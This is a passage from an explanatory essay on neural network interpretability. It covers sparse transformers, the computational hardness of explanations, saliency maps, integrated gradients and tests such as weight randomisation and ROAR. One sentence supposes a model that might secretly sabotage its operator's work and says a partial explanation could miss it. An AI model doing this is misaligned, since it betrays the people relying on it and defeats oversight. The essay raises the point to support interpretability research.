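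Rudin also rejects the assumption that readable models have to be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and the number of prior offences predicted new arrests about as accurately. One rule predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin argues that similar results can be expected elsewhere, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

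This works best for tables of facts that people already understand, such as ages and criminal records. In an image or a sentence, the individual inputs mean little, and a useful model has to construct its own intermediate concepts. Rudin and her collaborators built image classifiers that explain a decision by comparing parts of a picture with parts of stored examples. But Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, made barely visible changes to photographs that led such a classifier to match a bird's stomach with a stored picture of a head. Although the comparison looked readable, the network measured similarity differently from a human viewer.

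Rudin's objection to imperfect explanations is strongest when someone needs to justify an individual decision. An engineer looking for the cause of a common error can still learn a lot from an explanation that leaves out rare cases.

OpenAI has tried to train language models that are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. Each unit could therefore affect only a few others.

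The researchers wrote 20 simple tests that required a choice between two continuations, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each test, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when they fixed everything outside it at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. In the quotation-mark circuit, one unit responds to quotation marks of either kind and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then carries the type of the opening mark to where the closing mark belongs.

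Another circuit determines how many square brackets should close a nested list. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal over the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted an error they had not yet seen: a long list would dilute the average and make the model produce the wrong number of brackets. The model made this error when they tested it.

At a given size, sparser models predicted code less well, and the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Making them larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability. However, the researchers couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and leading language models have many thousands of times more.

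The two models in the experiment learned from the same kind of text and predicted it equally well, yet one had much smaller circuits. This suggests that the task doesn't explain all of the opacity of ordinary networks, and that some of it comes from the way training arranges their weights. Nobody knows how much of that opacity developers could remove from a model as capable as today's best.

### Questions that take too long to answer

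Computer scientists have also approached opacity by proving how much computation certain explanations require. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, single-layer linear classifiers and ReLU networks. The models all take inputs made of zeros and ones and answer yes or no. One question is how few of those zeros and ones would have to change to reverse the answer. If an automatic system rejects a journal submission, for instance, its author might want to know the smallest revision that would get it accepted.

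In this work, an algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem fast, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Under the usual assumptions, #P-complete counting problems and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

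| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the smallest change to the input that reverses it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of input values that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

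For a linear classifier, finding the smallest change that alters a decision only requires sorting the inputs by how much each supports that decision, then flipping the strongest ones until the decision changes. In a ReLU network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others. Trying every set of ten changes to an image of 784 black or white pixels would take about 2 × 10²² runs of the network. Barceló and colleagues also showed, under an additional unproven assumption, that this problem is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

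These results support the common view that networks are harder to explain than simpler models, but "fast" is relative to the size of the model. Turning a network into an enormous tree first wouldn't help, because just reading the tree could take longer than the original search. One result in the table also counts against equating computational hardness with opacity. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people commonly regard as readable. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

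Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended this approach to the insides of networks. One problem they studied is finding a circuit, below a given size, that reproduces the network's output when all units outside the circuit are removed. This is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow, and the smallest circuit is also hard to approximate under all five kinds of approximation they considered.

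Finding a circuit is easy if it only has to work and contain at least one unit it can't do without. Someone can remove the network's units one at a time until the output first changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may contain many useless units, but finding it takes at most one run of the network per unit. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular circuit-finding methods, which also delete components step by step, succeed because they solve easier problems like this one. That would also explain why the circuits they find sometimes match the network on the test data but fail on other inputs.

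This kind of hardness isn't unique to artificial networks. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, studied a mathematical model of biological circuits and proved that finding the neurons vital to a behaviour belongs to a class at least as hard as all those above. Even simulating these circuits is that hard, whereas a trained ReLU network produces its output in one forward pass.

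These theorems all describe the worst case. Assuming the standard conjectures, no fast method can work for every network, but the networks that training produces may be easier. Training itself is an encouraging precedent. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts Blum and Rivest's 1992 proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units can fit a given set of examples. Engineers still train networks with billions of weights, because they don't need a method that always finds a perfect fit.

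The comparison is less encouraging for checking the result. A developer can measure a trained network's errors on new examples, but someone who claims that a few input values guarantee a decision has to rule out every exception. Barceló and colleagues showed that this check is itself intractable in the worst case for ReLU networks. Adolfi and colleagues allow that real networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, although they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. They still argue that researchers should continue, either by looking for that structure or by asking questions with tractable answers.

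### Explanations too long for a person to follow

How long an explanation is and how hard it is to find are separate problems. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) emphasise length, doubting that anyone can reduce a network with terabytes of weights to a description short enough for a person to grasp without losing most of what matters. They recommend studying large-scale patterns in networks, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following molecules. They also note that in March 2025 Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, the technique Anthropic used to find its 30 million features.

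The argument about length applies more widely than DeepMind's decision, which is evidence about one technique, though it concerns complete explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason to expect at least some compression. A network that does well on new examples must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities allow a shorter description. But the shorter description could still be far too long. A terabyte compressed a thousandfold is still a gigabyte, as much text as well over a thousand long books. Finding the most compact version is also hard in general. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest sufficient number of hidden units is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

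Potts replies to the claim that complex systems must have uselessly complex explanations by comparing networks with organisms, which biologists haven't given up trying to explain. He expects networks to be easier to study because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He treats the failure of current methods as a reason to look for better ones. Determinism makes experiments repeatable, but explanations may still be long, and although people built the networks, they didn't design the methods that the networks learn.

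Whether people could ever understand such systems depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a system whose internal explanations fall within some class of complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids. The assumption would be false if a network relied on "alien concepts", which no amount of translation or teaching could convey to people.

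Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a conjecture on which interpretability research depends. They don't argue that it is true, and they leave the relevant class of complexity undefined. Without a definition, critics can't produce a clear counterexample, because a defender could say that any incomprehensible system lies outside the class. The successes so far are weak evidence for the principle, because the researchers already had the concepts they needed. The addition network used trigonometry, and the sparse models closed brackets and quotation marks. Failures are also inconclusive, since a concept that nobody has managed to translate may be difficult rather than impossible to translate.

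Even the weak form would be a problem for some people. An account of most of a model's behaviour could be enough for a researcher who wants to know how it usually does arithmetic, but not for someone checking whether it will ever sabotage its operator's work, because the sabotage might be in the unexplained part.

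## What does the gradient at one input say about the output?

The input gradient measures exactly how a network's output would change if a particular input changed slightly. This is much narrower than a full explanation of the network, which may be too long for anyone to follow if the network is large. Researchers have often used the gradient to explain why a network gave a particular output. That is a different question, and much of the work on input gradients is about how to infer the reasons for an output from its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

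### The slope at one input

If the entries of an input x change by small amounts d₁, d₂ and so on, the output becomes approximately

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

where g₁, g₂ and so on are the entries of the input gradient at x. No other linear formula is as accurate close to x, because the error of this one shrinks faster than the changes themselves. In a ReLU network there is no error at all until the change crosses a boundary between flat pieces. The small network y = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) has the gradient (6, −3) at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where y = 3. If x₂ rises to 1.5, the formula gives 1.5, which is right. If x₂ rises to 3, the formula gives −3, but the network outputs 0.

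In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this approximation to make saliency maps. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly it affects the score. They treated a deep network as a linear classifier near one photograph, with the gradient in place of the weights. One backward pass gives the derivative of a class's logit with respect to every pixel in each of three colour channels. The map shows the largest of the three absolute values at each pixel, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the logit most.

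Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million photographs labelled with the names of objects but not their positions. They still used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, and had an error rate of 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winner, whose system had learned from marked positions, had an error rate of 29.9%. Input gradients therefore contain some information about where an object is. It is harder to establish whether the maps show what a network relied on to name the object, and this needs separate tests.

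### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in an input. People who ask why a network gave an output usually want to know about contribution, which is how much an input's current value added to the output. The two differ even in a linear model. If a score is 6x₁ − 3x₂, its sensitivity to x₁ is always 6, but x₁ contributes nothing when it is 0 and 600 when it is 100.

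In a linear model, multiplying each input by its gradient gives its contribution, so some researchers do the same with deep networks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black pixels have the value 0, they always get a score of 0, so a map for a picture of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The products also may not add up to the output when a network has biases. For example, ReLU(x − 5) outputs 2 at x = 7, but its gradient there is 1, so the product is 7.

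A bigger problem is saturation, where an input has had a large effect but changing it a little further would have none. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, so the gradient times the input is also 0. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since moving x to 1.9 or 2.1 changes nothing. But 0 is the wrong value for x's contribution to the output, because x is the only input and the output would have been 0 instead of 1 if x had been 0.

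Softmax has a similar effect at the end of many classifiers. With two classes, the derivative of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the gap between the logits. When the network is very confident, with p at 0.999, that factor is about 0.001, so a small change to any pixel hardly changes the probability. Differentiating the logit instead avoids this flattening, but units inside the network can still saturate.

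### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution was to add up gradients between a reference input, called the baseline, and the actual input. Suppose the input moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x, and α is the fraction of the distance covered. Input i then changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all the inputs, of xᵢ − x′ᵢ times the derivative of the output with respect to input i. Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 must give the whole difference between the two outputs, F(x) − F(x′). The share that belongs to input i is its integrated gradient:

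IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the saturated network, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

For a real network, software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. If it uses only the endpoint x, the result here is 0. With 5 points it is 0.8, and with 101 it is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points, each needing a backward pass, usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

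They justified the method mainly with axioms, because they couldn't find an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the network it was explaining. Integrated gradients satisfy the following:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A feature that never affects the output gets zero.
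- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal attributions.
- Implementation invariance: networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.

A curved path from the baseline to the input would satisfy all of these properties except symmetry. The straight line is the only single path that satisfies symmetry for every network, but an average over several paths can satisfy it too, and can give a different answer. For example, take min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line, x₁ is always smaller, so it gets the whole output of 1. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics instead raises one feature at a time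 to its final value and averages over every possible order. The minimum stays at 0 until both features have risen, so whichever rises second gets all the credit, and each gets 1/2 on average. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

The method has helped people find faults in networks. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This led researchers to find that the architecture didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the name "charles" counted as evidence that a question was yes-or-no.

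### The choice of baseline

An integrated gradient explains the difference between the outputs at two inputs, so it depends on the baseline, which is the input chosen for comparison. In the saturated network, the attribution for x = 2 is 1 with a baseline of 0, but 0 with a baseline of 1, because the output is the same at x = 1 and x = 2.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image for an object classifier. Two baselines with a score of zero can still give different attributions. The small network y = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) outputs 0 at both (0, 0) and (0, 1), and 3 at (1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 6 and −3 with (0, 0) as the baseline. With (0, 1), they are 3 and 0, because x₂ has the same value in the baseline and the input. Both pairs add up to 3, and each correctly attributes the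 change in output from its own baseline.

For photographs, a black baseline again gives black pixels no credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the early part of a path from a zero baseline can pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data, where nothing in training constrained the gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines for a standard image classifier on 500 photographs. On a benchmark where higher is better, changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score of integrated gradients, from 0.156 with a black baseline to 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. An average-coloured baseline scored 0.272.

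One remedy, which *FRInGe* (2026) describes, is to average the attributions over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data. The result depends less on any single baseline, but someone still has to choose which baselines to average over. According to *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025), no rigorous theory identifies the best baseline for an arbitrary input.

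In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue that researchers often use a baseline without noticing. Multiplying the gradient by the input is the same as integrated gradients with one step and a baseline of zero. Some methods multiply the gradient by activations instead, so their hidden baseline is a layer of zeros, which may not correspond to any image. Cui and Fan compare giving an attribution without a baseline to giving a car's speed without saying what it is relative to.

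They also reject the advice to look for a baseline with a near-zero score. That advice can work for classifiers, where softmax pushes most probabilities towards zero. But an object detector also outputs box coordinates, and the one they tested still produced boxes and class scores for a completely black image. They think people should choose whichever input they want to compare with, run the network on it, and treat the attributions as explaining the difference between the two outputs. This advice is sensible and follows directly from the formula.

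Their proposal for judging attributions is less convincing. They prefer to measure how closely the attributions add up to the difference in the outputs. That catches numerical errors, such as those caused by using too few steps, but a method that gave the entire difference to the top-left pixel would get a perfect score.

An explicit baseline can also be useful because, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) observes, it makes clear what question someone is asking. This study applied integrated gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a simple three-variable model of chaotic flow, with the system's average state as the baseline. All three variables appeared to have little importance near the centre. A reader who knew the baseline would expect this, because there is little difference to explain when a state is close to the average.

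### Noisy maps and smoothing

Saliency maps of deep networks usually look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the background as well as the object. To investigate this, Smilkov and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to a photograph in small steps. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image correctly, but the derivatives with respect to a single pixel changed sharply. A ReLU network can produce such changes because its gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the boundaries.

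Their method, SmoothGrad, makes noisy copies of the photograph, computes a saliency map for each and averages the maps. The results looked good with noise of about 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The averaged maps of 200 photographs looked more coherent than the raw ones. But Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare them with, and acknowledged that scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decisions.

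Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an input gives exactly the gradient of a different function, the network's average output over those copies. In the saturated network at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 puts about 16% of the copies below 1, where the slope is 1. The smoothed gradient is therefore about 0.16, although the true gradient is 0. The smoothed value might be more useful to someone interested in larger changes, but it isn't the network's slope at that input. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies also contain values outside the valid input range, which adds noise to the averaged gradient.

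Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tried to measure what gradient maps lose when smoothed. They scored each map's graininess by its average spatial frequency, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Using the same architecture on several image collections, they varied only how smoothly the activation function bent at zero. Networks with sharper bends had grainier gradients. This suggests that much of the apparent noise reflects how abruptly the network's output changes, rather than an error in the map.

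Mehrpanah and colleagues scored the graininess of raw gradients at 0.390 for a small ReLU network trained on ten kinds of object. SmoothGrad reduced the score to 0.286, and they treat the difference of 0.104 as a measure of lost faithfulness. Training the network with a smoother activation function lowered the score for raw gradients to 0.202, and smoothing those gradients changed it by only 0.005. A developer could therefore get cleaner gradient maps by building a smoother network, but the maps would explain the new network and not the original one.

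Their measure gives the raw gradient a perfect score by definition, so it can't show whether the gradient was the right thing to compute. The measured loss can also be zero when two maps highlight different pixels, as long as the maps are equally grainy. Still, the results show that a method can produce a cleaner picture by changing what it explains, and that you can't tell this by looking at the picture.

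### A language model as a linear map

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) took several open language models and rewrote their whole computation for a given prompt as a linear map. The map goes from the prompt's embeddings to the output embedding, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. The method doesn't change the weights or the output. In the later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the map reproduced the output almost exactly, with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision, for models with up to 14 billion weights.

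The method relies on each operation in these models multiplying its input by something that depends on that input. For example, the activation function Swish is Swish(x) = x × s(x), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 2, s is about 0.881, so the output is about 1.762. Golden holds s at 0.881 and treats x as the only variable, which leaves the linear formula 0.881x. In attention, he fixes how much the model takes from each position in the prompt, and in normalisation, he fixes the number it divides by. Automatic differentiation then produces one matrix for each token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the model's output.

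These matrices aren't the ordinary Jacobian, which also includes the effect of x on s. The true slope of Swish at 2 is about 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.182 instead of 1.762. As this suggests, Golden found that the ordinary Jacobian times the input came nowhere near reproducing the output. For small changes, however, the ordinary derivative is much better:

| x | Swish(x) | Line with s held at its value for x = 2 | Line from the ordinary derivative at x = 2 |
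| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 |

Neither line is useful at x = −2. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) explain in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* that the two approaches give the same result for ReLU, where the frozen factor is 0 or 1 and doesn't change with small changes in the input, but differ for smooth activation functions, normalisation and attention. They argue that the frozen map is the better counterpart of a linear model's weights because it shows the operation the network applied to the input.

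Golden's map is exact only for the prompt he computed it from, so he calls the models "pointwise linear". Adding or replacing a token changes the attention, the normalisation and the activations, so all the frozen values must be recomputed. A ReLU network's linear formula stays exact throughout a flat piece, but Golden reports that his matrices become extremely different a short distance from the original input.

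Reproducing the output exactly is also weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds. Any number y can be written as (y/x) × x if x isn't zero, and for any list of two or more inputs that aren't all zero, infinitely many matrices produce a given output. Golden's map is more informative because it comes from the model's own operations, but he still had to decide what to hold fixed. That choice matters because many language models multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, holding x₁ fixed turns x₁x₂ into 2x₂ and attributes the whole output of 6 to x₂, while holding x₂ fixed gives 3x₁ and attributes it all to x₁.

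The matrices might still help people study a model. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions in each matrix accounted for most of its effect, and many of these corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "most". Golden also took a matrix from an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into the processing of "Here is a painting of the". The model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrix contained something about the bridge, but the steering experiments involved only a few prompts, and Golden describes them as pilot results.

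### What the input gradient leaves out

Functionally equivalent networks, which give the same output for every input, also have the same input gradients wherever those gradients exist. Sundararajan and colleagues made this property an axiom because training can arrive at different weights for the same function, and they didn't want the explanation of an output to depend on which weights it found. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad also satisfies the axiom, but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two popular methods that pass scores backwards by modified rules, don't.

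The axiom is reasonable for someone who wants to know which inputs affect the output. It also means that input gradients can't show how a network works inside. Two networks that compute the same function by entirely different methods have identical saliency maps and integrated gradients. Computing an input gradient is faster than estimating it from queries, but it reveals nothing about the mechanism that dense queries would miss.

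For language models, the equivalence has to hold for embeddings as well as for text. Two models could give the same output for every prompt and still respond differently to a slightly altered embedding that matches no token. Their gradients with respect to the embeddings would then differ, and someone who could only submit text couldn't detect the difference.

An input gradient also describes only the neighbourhood of one input. Consider two functions:

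f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 100 × ReLU(x − 5)

Below 5, f and g have the same value and the same gradient of 1 everywhere. At x = 6, f is 6 and g is 106. A person who computed the gradient at 4.99, or at a million points below 5, could not tell the two functions apart. Integrated gradients wouldn't help if both the baseline and the input were below 5, because the functions agree along the whole path.

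Smoothing could reveal the difference, but only if the noise is large enough to cross the kink. At x = 4.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves about 16% of the copies above 5, where g has a slope of 101, so g's average gradient is about 17 while f's is still 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, fewer than one copy in a million would cross 5, and the two averages would almost certainly be the same. Someone who doesn't already suspect a change near 5 has no reason to choose the larger noise.

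## Do gradient-based heat maps show what a network relied on?

People often use saliency maps to find out which parts of an image a network relied on. A hospital might want to know, for example, whether a network that diagnoses disease from X-rays responds to the lungs or to a watermark in the corner. These maps are difficult to check because anyone who already knew which pixels mattered wouldn't need one, as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out. Researchers have therefore had to test the maps indirectly, and a method that fails one test sometimes does well on another.

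### Randomised weights and labels

A saliency map can look very much like the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that marks where brightness changes sharply and uses nothing from the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether the maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. If a map barely changes, it can't help anyone find a fault in the weights, because a network that had learned nothing would produce much the same map.

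The plain gradient and GradCAM passed this test. GradCAM produces a coarse map using the gradient of a logit with respect to the last layer that still preserves positions in the image. Guided Backprop failed. It sets negative derivatives to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, which gives much cleaner pictures, but its maps showed no real change however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the maps from GradCAM and Guided Backprop, also failed.

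The results for integrated gradients and for the gradient times the input depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird after randomising several blocks of layers if they ignored the signs, but when they kept them, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

This happens because both methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, so the map partly reflects the picture. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. Suppose the trained network's gradient is (3, −1, 2, −4) and the randomised network's is (−2, 5, −3, 1). Multiplying each gradient by the pixel values gives (0, 0, 2, −4) and (0, 0, −3, 1). If we ignore the signs, both maps highlight the last two pixels, although the two gradients are very different.

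Sundararajan and Taly found that integrated gradients passes the randomization check if one keeps the signs of the attributions (cited in Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*). *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, for all tested methods that leave gradients unmodified during the backward pass, the heat maps change when the network's weights are randomized. The clear failures were therefore mostly methods that alter backpropagation.

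In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. The maps from integrated gradients also showed the digit, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake them for maps of a network that had learned the task.

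### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the images partly explained why trained and random networks had similar maps. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may well respond mainly to the digit, and a trained network should too, so a good method could produce similar maps for both.

They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they pasted together two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but both objects in a random one. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST images. The maps highlighted the digit in networks trained to name the digit, and the shape in networks trained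 to name the shape.

Yona and Greenfeld mostly compared these maps by eye, but they knew where the relevant object was, so their examples are good evidence that Guided Backprop is sometimes sensitive to the weights. The examples don't support using the method on ordinary photographs, where its maps hardly changed. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomisation test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

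Binder and colleagues objected to the way researchers score the test. One common measure, structural similarity, compares two maps patch by patch. Part of its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, a covariance of 0.8 gives a similarity of 0.8, and a covariance of 0 gives 0. Since low similarity counts as success, a map made of random noise gets an almost perfect score. Gradients of ReLU networks are noisy, so they have an advantage in this comparison that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

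Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to remain influential. They proved that if one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the less active group the larger positive contribution with a probability of only about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, the logits before and after randomising a single layer were strongly correlated.

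In another test, Binder and colleagues covered the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, reversing the ranking from the randomisation test. Some of the researchers had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, and the team acknowledges that covering patches creates unnatural images. They advise using randomisation as a yes-or-no check on whether a map responds to the weights, and not to rank the methods that pass.

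Some researchers still draw stronger conclusions from the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model "sees". But random noise would also have given a low similarity, so the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

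### Removing the highlighted pixels

If a heat map identifies the pixels that matter, removing them should make the network less accurate. But accuracy can also fall because a photograph with many missing pixels is unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar images rather than the loss of information.

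They therefore proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by a saliency method, replaces the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the result. The better the ranking, the lower the new networks' accuracy should be. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and compared the methods with a random ranking and an edge detector. Removing 90% of the pixels gave these results on two collections of photographs, one of birds and one of food:

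| How they ranked the pixels | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pixels removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| At random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided Backprop | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.4% | 8.3% |

Removing pixels at random did more damage than removing the ones that the gradient, integrated gradients or Guided Backprop ranked highest. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from noisy copies of the image, did even worse than the plain gradient. But squaring each gradient before averaging made it by far the best method in the table. If a pixel's derivative is 3 in one noisy copy and −3 in another, the ordinary average is 0, while the average of the squares is 9. SmoothGrad can therefore miss a pixel that strongly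 affects the output if the direction of the effect varies between copies.

The signs of the scores also explain part of the basic methods' poor results. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so a pixel with a large negative derivative counted as unimportant. When they squared the scores first, which gives the same ranking as ignoring the signs, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. Ordinary saliency maps usually show absolute values, so the table is weaker evidence against them than it looks, though such a small improvement over random is still little reason to recommend them.

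Retraining can also mislead, because the new network may use information that the original one ignored. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct map would highlight only that pixel, but a network retrained without it can learn the task from the second pixel with no loss of accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can make a good ranking look bad, and they removed different fractions of the pixels partly to detect this.

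*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue to the class. If a map highlights the outline of a bird, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the retrained network might still learn to recognise birds from that shape.

ROAR may also favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on small photographs and found that two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than its own. Smoothing its own maps almost eliminated the difference. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, with a later version presented at a 2026 workshop) reports that ROAR and a related test persistently favour blurry maps. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network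 can make up for scattered gaps more easily than for one large hole.

Testing a leading language model this way would take too much computation to be practical, because it would mean retraining the model for every method and every fraction of the input removed.

### Images with a known answer

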